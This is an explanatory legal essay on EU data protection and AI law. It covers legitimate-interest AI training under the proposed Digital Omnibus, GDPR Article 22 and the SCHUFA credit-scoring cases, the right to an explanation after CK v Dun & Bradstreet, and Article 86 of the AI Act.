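The EU may soon write AI training into the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. It would let companies rely on legitimate interests to train or operate AI, subject to certain conditions, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The Commission's draft of this rule, Article 88c, still required companies to weigh their interests against the data subject's and added an unconditional right to object.

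The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, first opposed the article. They took an explicit stance against it in a compromise text of April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Their position was stricter than that of the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which Agence Europe says had supported the idea with safeguards.

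Six months later the member states changed their minds, and on 21 October 2026 they agreed a negotiating position that includes the rule as Article 88bis. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises the rule as allowing companies to process personal data without consent to develop and operate AI, on the basis of a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f). It is not yet law. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), and Parliament and the member states then have to negotiate with the Commission.

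People disagree about how much the article would change. Cornelißen notes that AI companies already often rely on legitimate interests, so the rule would mainly settle a legal dispute. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the rule a "digital expropriation" and argues that the law would assume a company's interest prevails, even over people who have never been its customers. It adds that the Council's text refers to the existing right to object but requires no real safeguards of its own.

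The article's effect on strangers depends largely on whether authorities and courts would still carry out the third step. If they did, a stranger could still argue that her interests override the developer's, and the article would mostly spare companies an argument about the first step that they usually win anyway. If they took the article as a general permission, she would have only the right to object, which she could use only if she knew about the training. The article's reference to Article 6(1)(f) favours the first reading, since that provision includes the balance. But companies would surely cite the new article as a sign of how lawmakers want the interests balanced, much as the Cologne court cited the preamble of the AI Act.

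### Who does the weighing

In each of these cases the company was the first to weigh the interests. It decided how much its own interest mattered, estimated the harm to people it had mostly never met, and went ahead, or planned to, if it concluded that the harm didn't outweigh its interest. The company has to document its reasoning but doesn't have to publish it. The EDPB only suggests that authorities take into account whether a company has published it.

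There are good reasons for this arrangement. No regulator could approve every security camera, fraud check and search index in advance. The 1995 directive required companies to notify authorities of their processing. The GDPR dropped this general duty because, according to its preamble, it caused cost and paperwork without always improving protection. Asking everyone for consent would be slow and sometimes self-defeating, as with the phone fraudsters. A consent requirement would probably also have prevented search engines, which benefit almost everybody, including most of the people they index. The company also usually knows best what it is doing with the data.

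Courts and regulators can also review the company's decision. In UF and AB, the court overturned SCHUFA's three-year rule, and regulators held up Meta's training for almost a year and got it to add safeguards. A company that gets the balance wrong risks an order to stop and a large fine, which should make companies more careful when they decide.

The company itself weighs its interests against those of strangers. It knows in detail what it could gain but very little about what they could lose, and nobody represents them. The phone company could value its benefit from fraud prevention at a seven-figure sum each year, while a great many people each lost a little privacy and had little reason to calculate that loss. The GDPR has no rule for adding up such losses, although the EDPB treats the number of people affected as a sign of how serious the processing is.

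Later review does not fully make up for this. It usually begins only when somebody finds out and complains, and the court often has to work with the company's account of the facts. Review can also come too late. SCHUFA could delete an entry about an old debt, but the Cologne court accepted that Meta could remove data from a trained model only to a limited extent. Meta promised to leave such data out of future training, so that the information would gradually fade.

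The test seems to suit a person with a specific grievance better than a large group of strangers who each lose a little. Costeja González, UF and AB won their cases, and each could point to a particular entry and explain how it affected them. The consumer associations that lost in Germany were trying to stop an entire practice on behalf of people who mostly hadn't complained. But four cases don't prove much, and the associations had other problems, such as an overly broad claim in one case and a rushed procedure in the other.

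The GDPR gives people some opportunity to be heard before a company processes their data. When processing is likely to be very risky, the company must carry out an impact assessment and, "where appropriate", seek the views of the people affected or their representatives. That qualifier leaves the company a lot of discretion. The Cologne court also held that if Meta had failed to carry out a required assessment, the failure could have led to a fine but would not have made the training unlawful.

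## What counts as an automated decision and who must answer for it

CK could demand an explanation from Dun & Bradstreet because the law treats some scores as automated decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR defines these decisions and limits when a company may leave them to software. How the law applies therefore depends on what counts as a decision, and on which company makes it when one calculates a score and another acts on it.

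### When Article 22 applies

The GDPR's rule on automated decisions applies to a decision about a person that is "based solely on automated processing" and has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives the examples of software that refuses an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict whether she will pay her bills.

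A company may still leave such a decision to software if one of three exceptions applies:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the data subject and a controller
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards
- the data subject has given explicit consent

A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person give her own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. Tighter limits apply to using sensitive data, such as health data.

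A credit agency can rely on its legitimate interests to collect data about people who never chose it, but weighing those interests against theirs isn't enough to justify an automated decision about them. The agency also needs one of the listed exceptions, which don't include legitimate interests. Most people have no contract with a credit agency and have never consented to its scoring, so the agency usually has to find a law that authorises the decision.

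### The agency and the bank

A lender refused a loan to a German woman, known in court as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to delete some that she thought was wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% and described its method in broad terms, but it would not say which data it had used or how much each item counted, because it regarded this as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its business customers made the decisions.

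This left OQ with nobody to ask for an explanation. The lender had refused the loan but did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA, which had that information, said it had not decided anything.

OQ complained to the data protection commissioner in Hesse in October 2018. After the commissioner rejected the complaint in 2020, OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice. In *OQ v Land Hessen*, decided on 7 December 2023, the Court held that SCHUFA's calculation can itself be the automated decision.

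The Court addressed the conditions in paragraphs 43 to 50. The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble uses the word broadly enough to include a measure that significantly affects someone, and the Court thought this could cover the result of a credit calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. For the effect on OQ, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. It concluded that if a bank "draws strongly" on the score in this way, producing the score is itself a decision that significantly affects the applicant.

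In paragraphs 61 to 63, the Court explains why it did not treat the score as mere preparation for the bank's decision. If it had, SCHUFA would escape the rules on automated decisions, and applicants could not demand an explanation from it. The bank might owe them one, but it generally would not have the information.

One can object that the Court worked backwards from the result it wanted. In ordinary language a probability is not a decision, and the bank chooses the cut-off, so 85.96% may be good enough for one lender and too low for another. But the agency chooses where each person falls relative to that cut-off, and only the agency can explain that choice. The bank may still be responsible, since the Court left open whether its refusal also falls under Article 22.

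The judgment also settled a dispute about the wording of Article 22, which gives people a "right" not to be subject to automated decisions. In paragraph 52, the Court reads this as a prohibition in principle that applies even if nobody invokes it, rather than a right that restricts a company only once somebody claims it. A score of this kind is therefore unlawful unless an exception applies and the company provides the required safeguards (paragraph 64).

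This is a big advantage for people who do not know that software is assessing them. They cannot object under Article 21 to an assessment they are unaware of, but a prohibition binds the company even if nobody objects. Somebody still has to enforce it, though, and in OQ's case the regulator had sided with SCHUFA.

### One score, several banks

Genicot (2023), in *To Score Is to Decide*, expects the reasoning to matter beyond credit, wherever one organisation produces a score or profile and another uses it, and points out that landlords, employers and insurers also use credit scores. A firm that sells employers automated ratings of job applicants could be in the same position as SCHUFA.

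Genicot also identifies as a weakness that a score's status as a decision depends on how the buyer uses it. The same score could be a decision at a bank that rejects everyone below a cutoff but not at a bank that treats it as one factor among many. Yet an agency has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it can't know how every future buyer will use the score.

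His possible solution is to treat every credit agency score as a decision. He compares this with American law, which requires credit agencies to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, regardless of how the scores are later used. Treating every score as a decision would be simpler for everyone, but Article 22 would then apply to scores that had never affected anybody, which is hard to reconcile with its wording.

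### Proving that the score mattered

The Court of Justice could rely on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always follow the score. But an applicant who sues on her own has to show that the score mattered in her case, without access to the bank's files.

In 2022 and 2023, a woman applied to a series of banks for consumer loans of around €2,500 to €3,000. They all refused, mostly without giving a reason, and she sued SCHUFA in Bayreuth. SCHUFA argued that she had to prove that a particular bank had relied decisively on its score and that this had seriously harmed her. It also said that its contracts prohibited customers from processing the score automatically.

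In LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the regional court rejected this defence on 29 April 2025. It presumed that the banks had relied on the scores, because they had paid for them and SCHUFA plays a central role in German lending. SCHUFA could have rebutted this presumption but offered no evidence that its customers decided in some other way. The court also thought that a bank handling small loans in bulk would be highly unlikely to check a refusal individually after a bad SCHUFA report. For larger loans, it accepted that a bank might well treat even a good score as only one factor.

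The woman still had to show that a company had turned her down after receiving a score. The judge went through SCHUFA's list of enquiries with her, and she explained what she had applied for each time. She did not claim every entry, and the court left out enquiries for which SCHUFA had sent no score.

None of the exceptions in Article 22 applied to SCHUFA. It had no contract with the woman it scored, nobody suggested that she had consented, and the court found no valid law that authorised the scoring. SCHUFA also had no procedure for a human to review the calculation, although people could have individual entries corrected or deleted.

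The court awarded her €3,000, less than the €5,000 minimum she had asked for, for the feeling of powerlessness that comes from not knowing which data count against her or how to behave. It reduced the sum partly because the banks might well have refused her even if SCHUFA had followed the rules. She also lost several of her other claims and had to pay three quarters of the costs, so her win would not encourage many people to sue over a small loan.

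Several higher courts ruled less favourably for applicants. In February 2025 the Munich appeal court (OLG München, *Kein Anspruch auf Unterlassung der Erstellung automatisiert verarbeiteter Scorewerte*, 2025) refused to stop SCHUFA from producing automated scores, reasoning that a score has no effect on a person if no third party learns of it. The Bayreuth court agreed on this point, remarking that SCHUFA can calculate whatever it likes until it sends a particular score to a customer and the score makes a real difference there.

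### The Federal Court's presumption

On 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the BGH, ruled on the proof problem in four cases against SCHUFA. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one of them. In October 2023 SCHUFA sent a man a table of every score it had passed on about him in the previous twelve months. According to the table, the probability that he would pay ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% in enquiries from the same bank, and SCHUFA did not explain the difference. A court in Chemnitz rejected his claim for an explanation, but the appeal court in Dresden granted part of it.

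The BGH agreed that the calculation itself is a decision, even before SCHUFA sends the result to anyone. But it said the Dresden court was wrong to treat it as irrelevant whether the score had affected the man. Under the BGH's reading, a score significantly affects someone only if a third party relies on it decisively when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. SCHUFA said it calculated his "base score" of 20.22% only for his own information and never passed it on. If the Dresden court finds this is true, he has no right under this rule to an explanation of that score.

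The applicant has the burden of proof, but the BGH made it much lighter. He must show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company, or one affiliated with it, made an unfavourable decision about a contract at around the same time. The court will then presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this. The BGH based the rule on the EU principle that people must be able to enforce their rights in practice. It expressly departed from the stricter standards of several appeal courts, including those in Munich, Hamm and Stuttgart.

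SCHUFA's side pointed out that banks have a legal duty to assess creditworthiness themselves. The BGH replied that this duty does not show how much weight the score carries in practice.

The presumption will sometimes be wrong, because timing is weak evidence of a cause. A bank normally asks for a score whenever someone applies for a loan, so it will have received one shortly before a refusal even when it refuses for another reason, such as a low income. But SCHUFA has contracts with the banks and can ask them how they decide, which the applicant can't. If the presumption is wrong and SCHUFA fails to rebut it, SCHUFA explains a score that made no difference. Without the presumption, many people whose scores did make a difference would get no explanation.

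The man has not won yet. The BGH set aside the judgments in all four cases and sent them back to Dresden, partly because some of the orders were too vaguely worded. *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the claimants may now make their requests more precise. The BGH also made clear that SCHUFA's 2023 letters were not enough if the claimants do have a right to an explanation.

### Did SCHUFA win?

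*Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) reports that SCHUFA treated the rulings as a success in a press release. SCHUFA had some reason to, since it had appealed and the BGH had set aside the judgments against it. SCHUFA does not have to explain its calculation in detail to everyone who asks.

Hubrig sees the presumption as real progress. She calls it a "lightning and thunder" rule because when SCHUFA sends a score (the lightning) and the company then refuses the contract (the thunder), the court assumes that the first caused the second. But she objects that people can examine the calculation only after they have lost a loan or a flat because of it. In her view, the right should let people control how others use their data, but the BGH has turned it into a way of limiting damage afterwards.

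Three weeks before the rulings, the law professor Ruth Janal (2026) wrote in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* that most German civil courts were defending their old case law with new arguments instead of making EU law effective. She suggested they look to France, where private agencies may not collect data about consumers at all. The BGH has since applied, at least on the question of proof, the principle of effectiveness that she accused the courts of neglecting.

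Hubrig's objection is harder to answer, because the BGH's position follows fairly naturally from the text. The right to a detailed account depends on an automated decision with significant effects, and a score that nobody has used has none. But a person may need to understand her score before she applies for anything. If SCHUFA has mixed her up with somebody else, she would rather find out before she loses a flat over it. She can ask SCHUFA for her data at any time, which may reveal a wrong entry but won't show how much each entry matters.

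People can use the BGH's presumption to get a detailed explanation only if a company has made an unfavourable decision about them. Complaints about SCHUFA's new score, introduced in spring 2026 with twelve published criteria, give an idea of who this can exclude. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), quotes a man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts who felt harmed by his score of 695. Other people's ratings fell although neither their finances nor their payment habits had changed. The federation warns that such complaints do not show how common these problems are.

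### Germany's new scoring law

Since 20 November 2026, section 37a of Germany's data protection act has regulated scoring. Its predecessor, section 31, covered only the use of scores. The Wiesbaden court doubted that section 31 authorised SCHUFA to create them, and the Bayreuth court found that it didn't.

In response to the 2023 judgment, the German government drafted section 37a in 2024. According to Blasek (2025), the draft used Article 22's exception for decisions that national law authorises, and gave people a right to information from whoever makes the scores. Parliament's term ended before it could vote on the draft. The version now in force passed in 2026 as part of a law on consumer credit, and vzbv describes it as Germany's first comprehensive legal basis for scoring. It sets rules on transparency and on which data may go into a score.

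A credit agency can now argue that the law authorises its scores, an argument that failed for SCHUFA in Bayreuth. But the Court of Justice requires such a law to protect people against errors and discrimination, and to let them reach a human, give their view and challenge the decision. The agency still needs a legal ground such as legitimate interests, and a national law may not decide in advance how its interests weigh against those of the person scored.

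The new law probably does not weaken the right to an explanation. People still enforce that right under the GDPR, and the BGH applies it whether or not the automated decision was lawful. So section 37a may end the argument that SCHUFA's scoring is illegal, but SCHUFA still has to explain scores that have kept someone from getting a contract.

Some of its effects are uncertain. In June 2026, vzbv asked whether it would cover every credit score that companies buy from outside providers, and how people would find out whether scoring had affected their chances of getting a loan or phone contract. It also wanted a way to account for unusual personal circumstances, which a statistical score can easily miss.

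### Uber's drivers

The largest fine in this area concerned people who use the system that decides about them. According to EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (8 October 2026), the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for fully automated decisions to block drivers' accounts, which left those drivers unable to earn anything through Uber. Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and blocked them permanently if their ratings stayed low.

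The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions. Uber has stopped the practice but has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

Responsibility for the decision was much clearer than in SCHUFA's cases. Passengers gave the ratings, but Uber ran the software that used them to block accounts. The drivers dealt with Uber directly and noticed at once when they could no longer work. They could also find other drivers with the same problem, and 171 of them in France complained through a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The French regulator passed the case to its Dutch counterpart because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

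People who apply for loans rarely have these advantages. Each gets a separate refusal from a different bank, and the company that calculated the score may not appear in the letter. Even the drivers waited a long time. The incidents dated from 2018 to 2022, and the fine became public only in 2026.

### A human who approves everything

Suppose a lender's software marks each loan application "accept" or "refuse", and an employee has to confirm the result. She handles 300 applications a day and hasn't changed a result in a year. If her click counts as human involvement, the lender can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by paying one person to confirm the software's results.

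European regulators' 2018 guidelines require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. An employee who could in theory overrule the software but has no time to read the file would probably not meet that standard.

Under the SCHUFA judgment, the answer is different when the score comes from outside the bank. If the bank relies strongly on the score, the agency's calculation is itself the decision. No human takes part in that calculation, so it makes no difference that somebody at the bank signs the refusal. SCHUFA instructed its customers by contract not to process the score automatically, and the Bayreuth court still presumed that they had complied.

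It is less clear whether the same reasoning applies when a lender uses its own software. The Court of Justice worried that neither company could explain the result, but a lender that does its own scoring has all the information. A court could still treat the software's recommendation as the decision, because it affects the applicant just as much, or it could look only at the employee's part. Then, oddly, a bank that rubber-stamps scores might avoid Article 22 more easily if it calculates them itself than if it buys them.

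It is also hard to tell from outside whether an employee is really deciding. If she never overrules the software, she may not be checking it, or it may be right nearly every time. It would help to know whether she sees anything besides the score, how long she spends on each case and whether she can give her own reasons, but an applicant can't easily find this out.

In OQ's case the score settled almost every application. The Court did not specify how much influence is enough, so it is unclear whether a bank "draws strongly" on a score that settles six applications in ten. If a bank employee really weighs the score against other things, Article 22 may not apply, and the applicant may lose her right to a detailed explanation even though a better score would have got her the loan.

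### A ranking that leaves someone out

Many AI systems rank people rather than reject them. If 400 people apply for a job, an AI tool ranks them, and the recruiter reads only the top 20 applications, the woman ranked 21st gets a rejection that no human has considered.

She has a good case. The ranking works as a refusal for her, and the GDPR's preamble mentions online recruiting without human intervention. The recruiter does choose among the first twenty, but never considers the other 380. If a different company supplied the ranking, the employer relied on it about as strongly as the banks relied on SCHUFA's scores.

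Now suppose nobody applied. The recruiter asks an AI tool to search public profiles and suggest ten people to contact, and the same woman ranks eleventh. The tool has evaluated her personal data, and she may have lost a chance at a better job. But she has received no refusal and does not know the search took place. The BGH's presumption would not help her, because it starts from an unfavourable decision about a contract and she can't point to one.

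A court might also doubt that this affected her significantly. The recruiter might not have hired her anyway, and people often miss opportunities they never hear about. One missed message is a small thing, but if many recruiters use the same tool and it always puts her just below the cut-off, it could hold back her whole career. Each search might still be too minor for Article 22, which applies to each decision separately.

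The prohibition binds the company whether or not she complains, so a regulator could in principle examine the tool on its own initiative. But the regulator would have to show that leaving someone out of a list significantly affects her, which is far from certain. Article 22 seems to offer much more to people who asked for something and were refused than to people whom an AI system passes over without their knowledge.

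### The proposed rewrite

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus would rewrite Article 22, which now begins with a right not to be subject to automated decisions and then lists three exceptions. The new version would state that companies may make such decisions only in those three cases. Logically, this changes little, because the Court of Justice already reads the article as a prohibition with exceptions. But the new wording would present automated decisions as something companies may do under conditions, and courts might therefore read the conditions less strictly.

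The exception for contracts would change more. At present, an applicant can argue that an automated decision is not necessary for a contract if an employee could have made it. The Commission's text would rule out this argument. This would make it easier for a bank to let software decide loan applications, although the applicant could still ask for a human to step in afterwards and contest the result.

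Like the rule on AI training, the rewrite is not yet law, and the member states and the European Parliament still have to negotiate it.

The exception requires a contract between the data subject and "a data controller", and the Commission would leave that phrase as it is. Its meaning matters a lot to people who have no contract with the company that scores them. The Bayreuth court took it to mean SCHUFA itself, which had no contract with the woman it scored. But a bank is a data controller too, and SCHUFA could argue that its score is necessary for the bank's contract with her. If courts accepted that, a credit agency could rely on a contract it is not party to, and the Commission's new wording would stop the applicant from replying that a human could have assessed her instead.

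## What an affected person is entitled to be told

When a score counts as an automated decision, the person it concerns can ask the company how it arrived at the result. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about what the processing is likely to mean for her. The company should also have given her this information without being asked, when it first told her about the processing. CK's case against Dun & Bradstreet settled much of what "meaningful information" means here.

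### From information to explanation

The word "explanation" appears in the GDPR's preamble but not in Article 15 or Article 22. The preamble helps courts interpret the articles but creates no rights of its own. Some scholars, including Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi in 2017, therefore argued that the regulation contained no right to an explanation. Others found one in Article 15. Richard de la Tour cited both sides in his opinion on CK's case.

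The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the right exists. It reasoned that people may contest an automated decision and give their own view of it, but can't do either properly without understanding the reasons for it. The Court also compared translations of the word "meaningful". The Dutch and Portuguese versions are closer to "useful", the Romanian is closer to "relevant", and the English and German words can mean both "easy to understand" and "of some value". The Court decided that all these meanings apply together, so a company can't satisfy the rule with information that is clear but useless, or useful but too technical for most people to understand.

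The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. This mattered to CK because the information Dun & Bradstreet had given her did not fit the phone company's refusal. Dun & Bradstreet must explain the difference if the Vienna court finds that the firm gave one result to her and another to the phone company. CK is also entitled to see the profile that Dun & Bradstreet produced for the phone company.

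### Why the algorithm is not enough

The Vienna court had asked an expert what Dun & Bradstreet needed to disclose. The expert said CK should receive the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. For example, everyone aged 30 to 39 might receive the same value for age.

The Court of Justice held that a company has to find a simple way to tell the person which of her data it used and how those data led to the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company also can't refuse to explain its system by saying it is too complicated.

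This helps someone who would otherwise receive twenty pages of equations, but it also lets the company withhold the document that a statistician working for her would most like to see. Richard de la Tour considered the argument that nobody can check an algorithm without seeing it, but thought the right was meant to help the person herself understand. One objection is that people often need someone else's help to understand technical matters. CK had a lawyer, and she could have shown the formula to an expert or a consumer organisation.

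The Court suggested that one way to explain a result is to tell the person how far different data would have changed it, which is called a counterfactual explanation. It said the Vienna court could find such an explanation sufficiently clear, so other methods remain possible and this one may not be enough in every case. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss legal commentary, describes counterfactual explanation as a good method.

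### One refusal, two true explanations

Suppose a credit agency's formula starts at 560 points, adds 5 for each year at the current address and subtracts 30 for each missed payment. A lender requires 575. An applicant has lived at her address for four years and has one missed payment on record, so she scores 560 + 20 − 30 = 550, and the lender refuses her.

The agency could tell her that without the missed payment she would have had 580 points and passed. It could also tell her that she would have passed after nine years at her address, since 560 + 45 − 30 = 575. Both statements are true, but she already knows that she has lived there for four years, so she learns from the second only that she could wait another five.

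The first statement gives her something to check. Perhaps she paid that bill on time and the company credited the money to another customer, or the debt belongs to someone with the same name. If so, she can have the entry corrected and apply again.

Under the judgment, the applicant must be able to understand which of her data the agency used, so the agency can't leave out her payment history altogether. If it could choose freely, it would have a reason to mention only the address, because that is unlikely to start a dispute. The applicant has a separate right, under the opening words of Article 15(1), to see her data and check that they are correct.

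She needs both rights here. She would learn from the record alone that the agency had noted a missed payment, but not that it took away as many points as six years at the same address would add. If she received only the statement about her address, she might never learn about the missed payment.

The formula in this example is so short that the agency might do best to print it. The Court objected to complex formulas, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reads the judgment as ruling out "a formula the person cannot use", but the applicant can easily use this one. Many real scoring systems combine far more data, and the effect of one item may depend on the others. In that case, the agency could not say that a missed payment always lowers the score by 30 points.

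The agency also may not know that the lender requires 575. It can tell her that her score would have been 580, but only the lender can say whether that would have been enough. The Court gave a credit profile as an example of the result that a company must explain, so the agency probably only has to explain the score.

### Trade secrets and other people's data

An applicant can understand an explanation without knowing whether it is true. The expert in Vienna therefore also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to hand over other people's scores, calculated by the same rule, from the six months before and after CK's. According to Richard de la Tour, the expert asked for at least 25 comparable cases, with names.

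If somebody else with four years at the same address and one missed payment had received 570 points, the agency must have used something it left out of its explanation. The applicant could discover this by comparing their scores, but not from her own data alone, because her 550 points fit the invented formula exactly.

But CK would then learn about the finances of 25 strangers. Dun & Bradstreet also regarded its algorithm as a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that if a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data, it must give the material to the supervisory authority or the court. That body weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see, but it must not deny her all information.

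The company can therefore no longer decide for itself that its secrecy matters more than her understanding. Austrian law had made this easy by generally denying people access to their data when access would endanger a business secret. The Court held that a member state may not decide the outcome of every case in advance.

As the Vienna court had itself pointed out, a drawback of the procedure is that a person who is not allowed to see the detailed information may be unable to check the explanation or challenge the decision. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) similarly points out that consumers still have no right to get the protected details directly, though it describes the procedure as a first step. They must rely on a regulator or judge to examine the material well. CK had some reason to be wary of this, since the Vienna city authority had thought Dun &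 Bradstreet's original answer was good enough. But a regulator can compare many people's scores without showing them to anyone, which would be hard to arrange for each applicant.

Richard de la Tour expected few conflicts over trade secrets, because a company does not have to reveal its algorithm. That seems right if the aim is only to give people a simple account, but it is less convincing if they should also be able to test that account. But he also wanted the information to be complete enough for a person to verify that the stated method led to her result, and he suggested providing anonymised examples of other people's scores for comparison.

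The Court did not include this requirement in its ruling. It did confirm that people can check whether their personal data are correct. In the invented case, the applicant can find out whether she missed a payment, but a national court or authority would have to order any disclosure that lets her check whether the agency actually subtracts 30 points for it.

### Austria after the judgment

Twelve days after the judgment, the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial services about credit scoring. It said that companies now had to meet a high standard, that a general description of the scoring method would probably not be enough, and that each answer had to address the individual's case. It also warned that it could fine companies that failed to answer properly or did not cooperate.

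This is stricter than the European regulators' 2018 guidelines, which suggested that companies give general information about the factors and their overall weight. In the invented case, an agency that followed only the guidelines might tell every applicant that payment history matters more than length of residence. The woman with 550 points would still not know that the agency had recorded a missed payment against her.

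Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), also ordered the credit agency KSV1870 to provide a complete and intelligible answer within four weeks. The order followed a complaint that noyb brought for one man against the agency and an energy company.

On 11 June 2026, Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, confirmed an important limit. In April 2019 a mail-order company had asked a credit agency for a man's score. The company uses such information to decide whether a customer may pay by instalments or after delivery, and its software can automatically refuse these options if the score is bad. In April 2021 the man asked the agency what information it held about him. The data protection authority found in January 2022 that the agency had not given him the information Article 15(1)(h) requires, and a lower court agreed in November 2025.

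The lower court thought it was enough that the agency's customers treated its scores as a decisive factor. On appeal, the agency asked whether it had to explain a score that might have contributed to some decision "somehow, somewhere, at some time".

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof annulled the ruling. It held that the right depends on an actual automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and that the possibility of one is not enough. The lower court had established how the mail-order company could use scores, but not whether the company had refused this man anything or how any refusal had affected him.

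The German BGH likewise requires a score to have had consequences, but it presumes that the score was decisive if a refusal came around the same time. The Austrian ruling contains no such presumption, which could be a serious obstacle for online shoppers. If a customer's score is bad, the website may not offer payment by invoice, and the customer may think that nobody can pay that way. To get an explanation, he would need to find out what the shop did with the score. The man in this case would have to do so for an enquiry from 2019, and more than five years after his first request he still had no final answer.

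### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act contains a second right to an explanation, which applies even if the decision was not fully automated. Under the official text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, anyone subject to a decision can claim an explanation if the deployer based the decision on output from a listed high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

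The list covers uses such as recruitment, education, credit scoring, law enforcement and border control. Article 86 excludes one group of listed systems, the safety components of critical infrastructure such as road traffic and water supply. The system must also count as AI under the Act. The formula with 560 points may not count if an employee of the credit agency simply wrote it down, but a system that learned its weights from data on past borrowers probably would.

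Article 86 requires the deployer to explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Suppose an AI system gives a loan applicant a score of 550, and a loan officer looks at the score, her income and her rent, then refuses the loan mainly because the rent is too high. The bank would have to tell her this and explain how the loan officer used the score. Article 86 does not clearly require the bank to explain why the score was 550.

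The European consumer organisation BEUC wants a broader reading. Its *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the standard from CK's case should apply here too, because both laws are meant to help people use their other rights. CDBF also thinks the judgment could become relevant to Article 86. If courts agree, the applicant could expect to learn about the missed payment from the bank as well.

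BEUC also thinks that an explanation should help people notice breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight, so that they can complain to the authorities. This would be useful, but it is hard to find in Article 86, because the main elements of a decision about one loan don't normally include how the developer tested its system. BEUC has a stronger case for a deadline, because Article 86 doesn't set one, while the GDPR normally gives companies a month. BEUC has asked the EU for guidelines under which a deployer that refuses to explain would have to say why within a short, fixed time.

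Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc reads this as referring mainly to the GDPR, so the new right matters when someone can't get an explanation under Article 15(1)(h). The obvious case is when an employee really considers the software's result and makes her own decision, because Article 22 may not apply then.

A bank may need help explaining such a decision to an applicant. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must give deployers the information they need to interpret its output. Some software can generate an explanation of a single result, such as a counterfactual, but people may read too much into the explanation. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes adding a card that states which conclusions the explanation does and doesn't support. Developers would have to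 design the card for each explanation method and use. A deployer could use the card as a starting point for its own explanation.

This works best if the bank runs the system itself. If it buys a finished score, the credit agency is probably the deployer, because the agency uses the system under its own authority. But Article 86 covers only decisions made by the deployer, and here the bank makes the decision. The bank could say it never used an AI system, and the agency could say it made no decision. OQ faced much the same problem with SCHUFA. A court could again treat the score as the agency's decision, but that is harder to justify when a loan officer has genuinely weighed the score against other things.

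### Since when?

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but probably almost no one can use it yet. Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows that the EU postponed the main rules for high-risk systems but not the chapter containing this right.

The reason is a transitional rule, which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended in July. If a high-risk system was on the market or in use before the main rules take effect, the AI Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly after that date. For listed uses such as credit scoring, the date is 2 December 2027, so the transitional rule covers every scoring system that banks use today.

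Read literally, this means a bank owes no explanation under Article 86 now, and may not owe one in 2030 either if it keeps the same system. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, since their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

A court might read the rule more narrowly. The regulation's preamble justifies it by the need to give providers enough time, and a bank does not need years to tell an applicant why it refused her. But the rule itself refers to "operators", which the AI Act defines to include deployers.

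### What each right requires

The two rights differ most in how much of the decision software must make and in who has to explain it.

| | Article 15(1)(h) GDPR | Article 86 AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | The company must process data about the person | Not required |
| Full automation | Required, but a score can itself be the decision if others rely on it strongly | Not required, as long as the deployer bases its decision on the system's output |
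| Who must answer | The controller responsible for the automated decision, which may be a credit agency | The deployer that took the decision, such as a bank or employer |
| Bystanders | Only if there is an automated decision about them | Only if they are subject to a decision |

Article 86 does not require personal data, but this will seldom make a difference, because a bank or employer can hardly make a decision about someone without handling any data about her. A possible exception is a company that uses AI to decide which of two warehouses to close and gives the system only figures about the buildings. A worker who loses her job as a result could try to rely on Article 86, if the system is on the Act's list and a court accepts that the decision was about her.

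Bystanders can use either right only if somebody has made a decision about them. If a bank refuses a woman a mortgage, her husband may lose the home they hoped to live in, but he can't demand an explanation, because the decision was only about her application.

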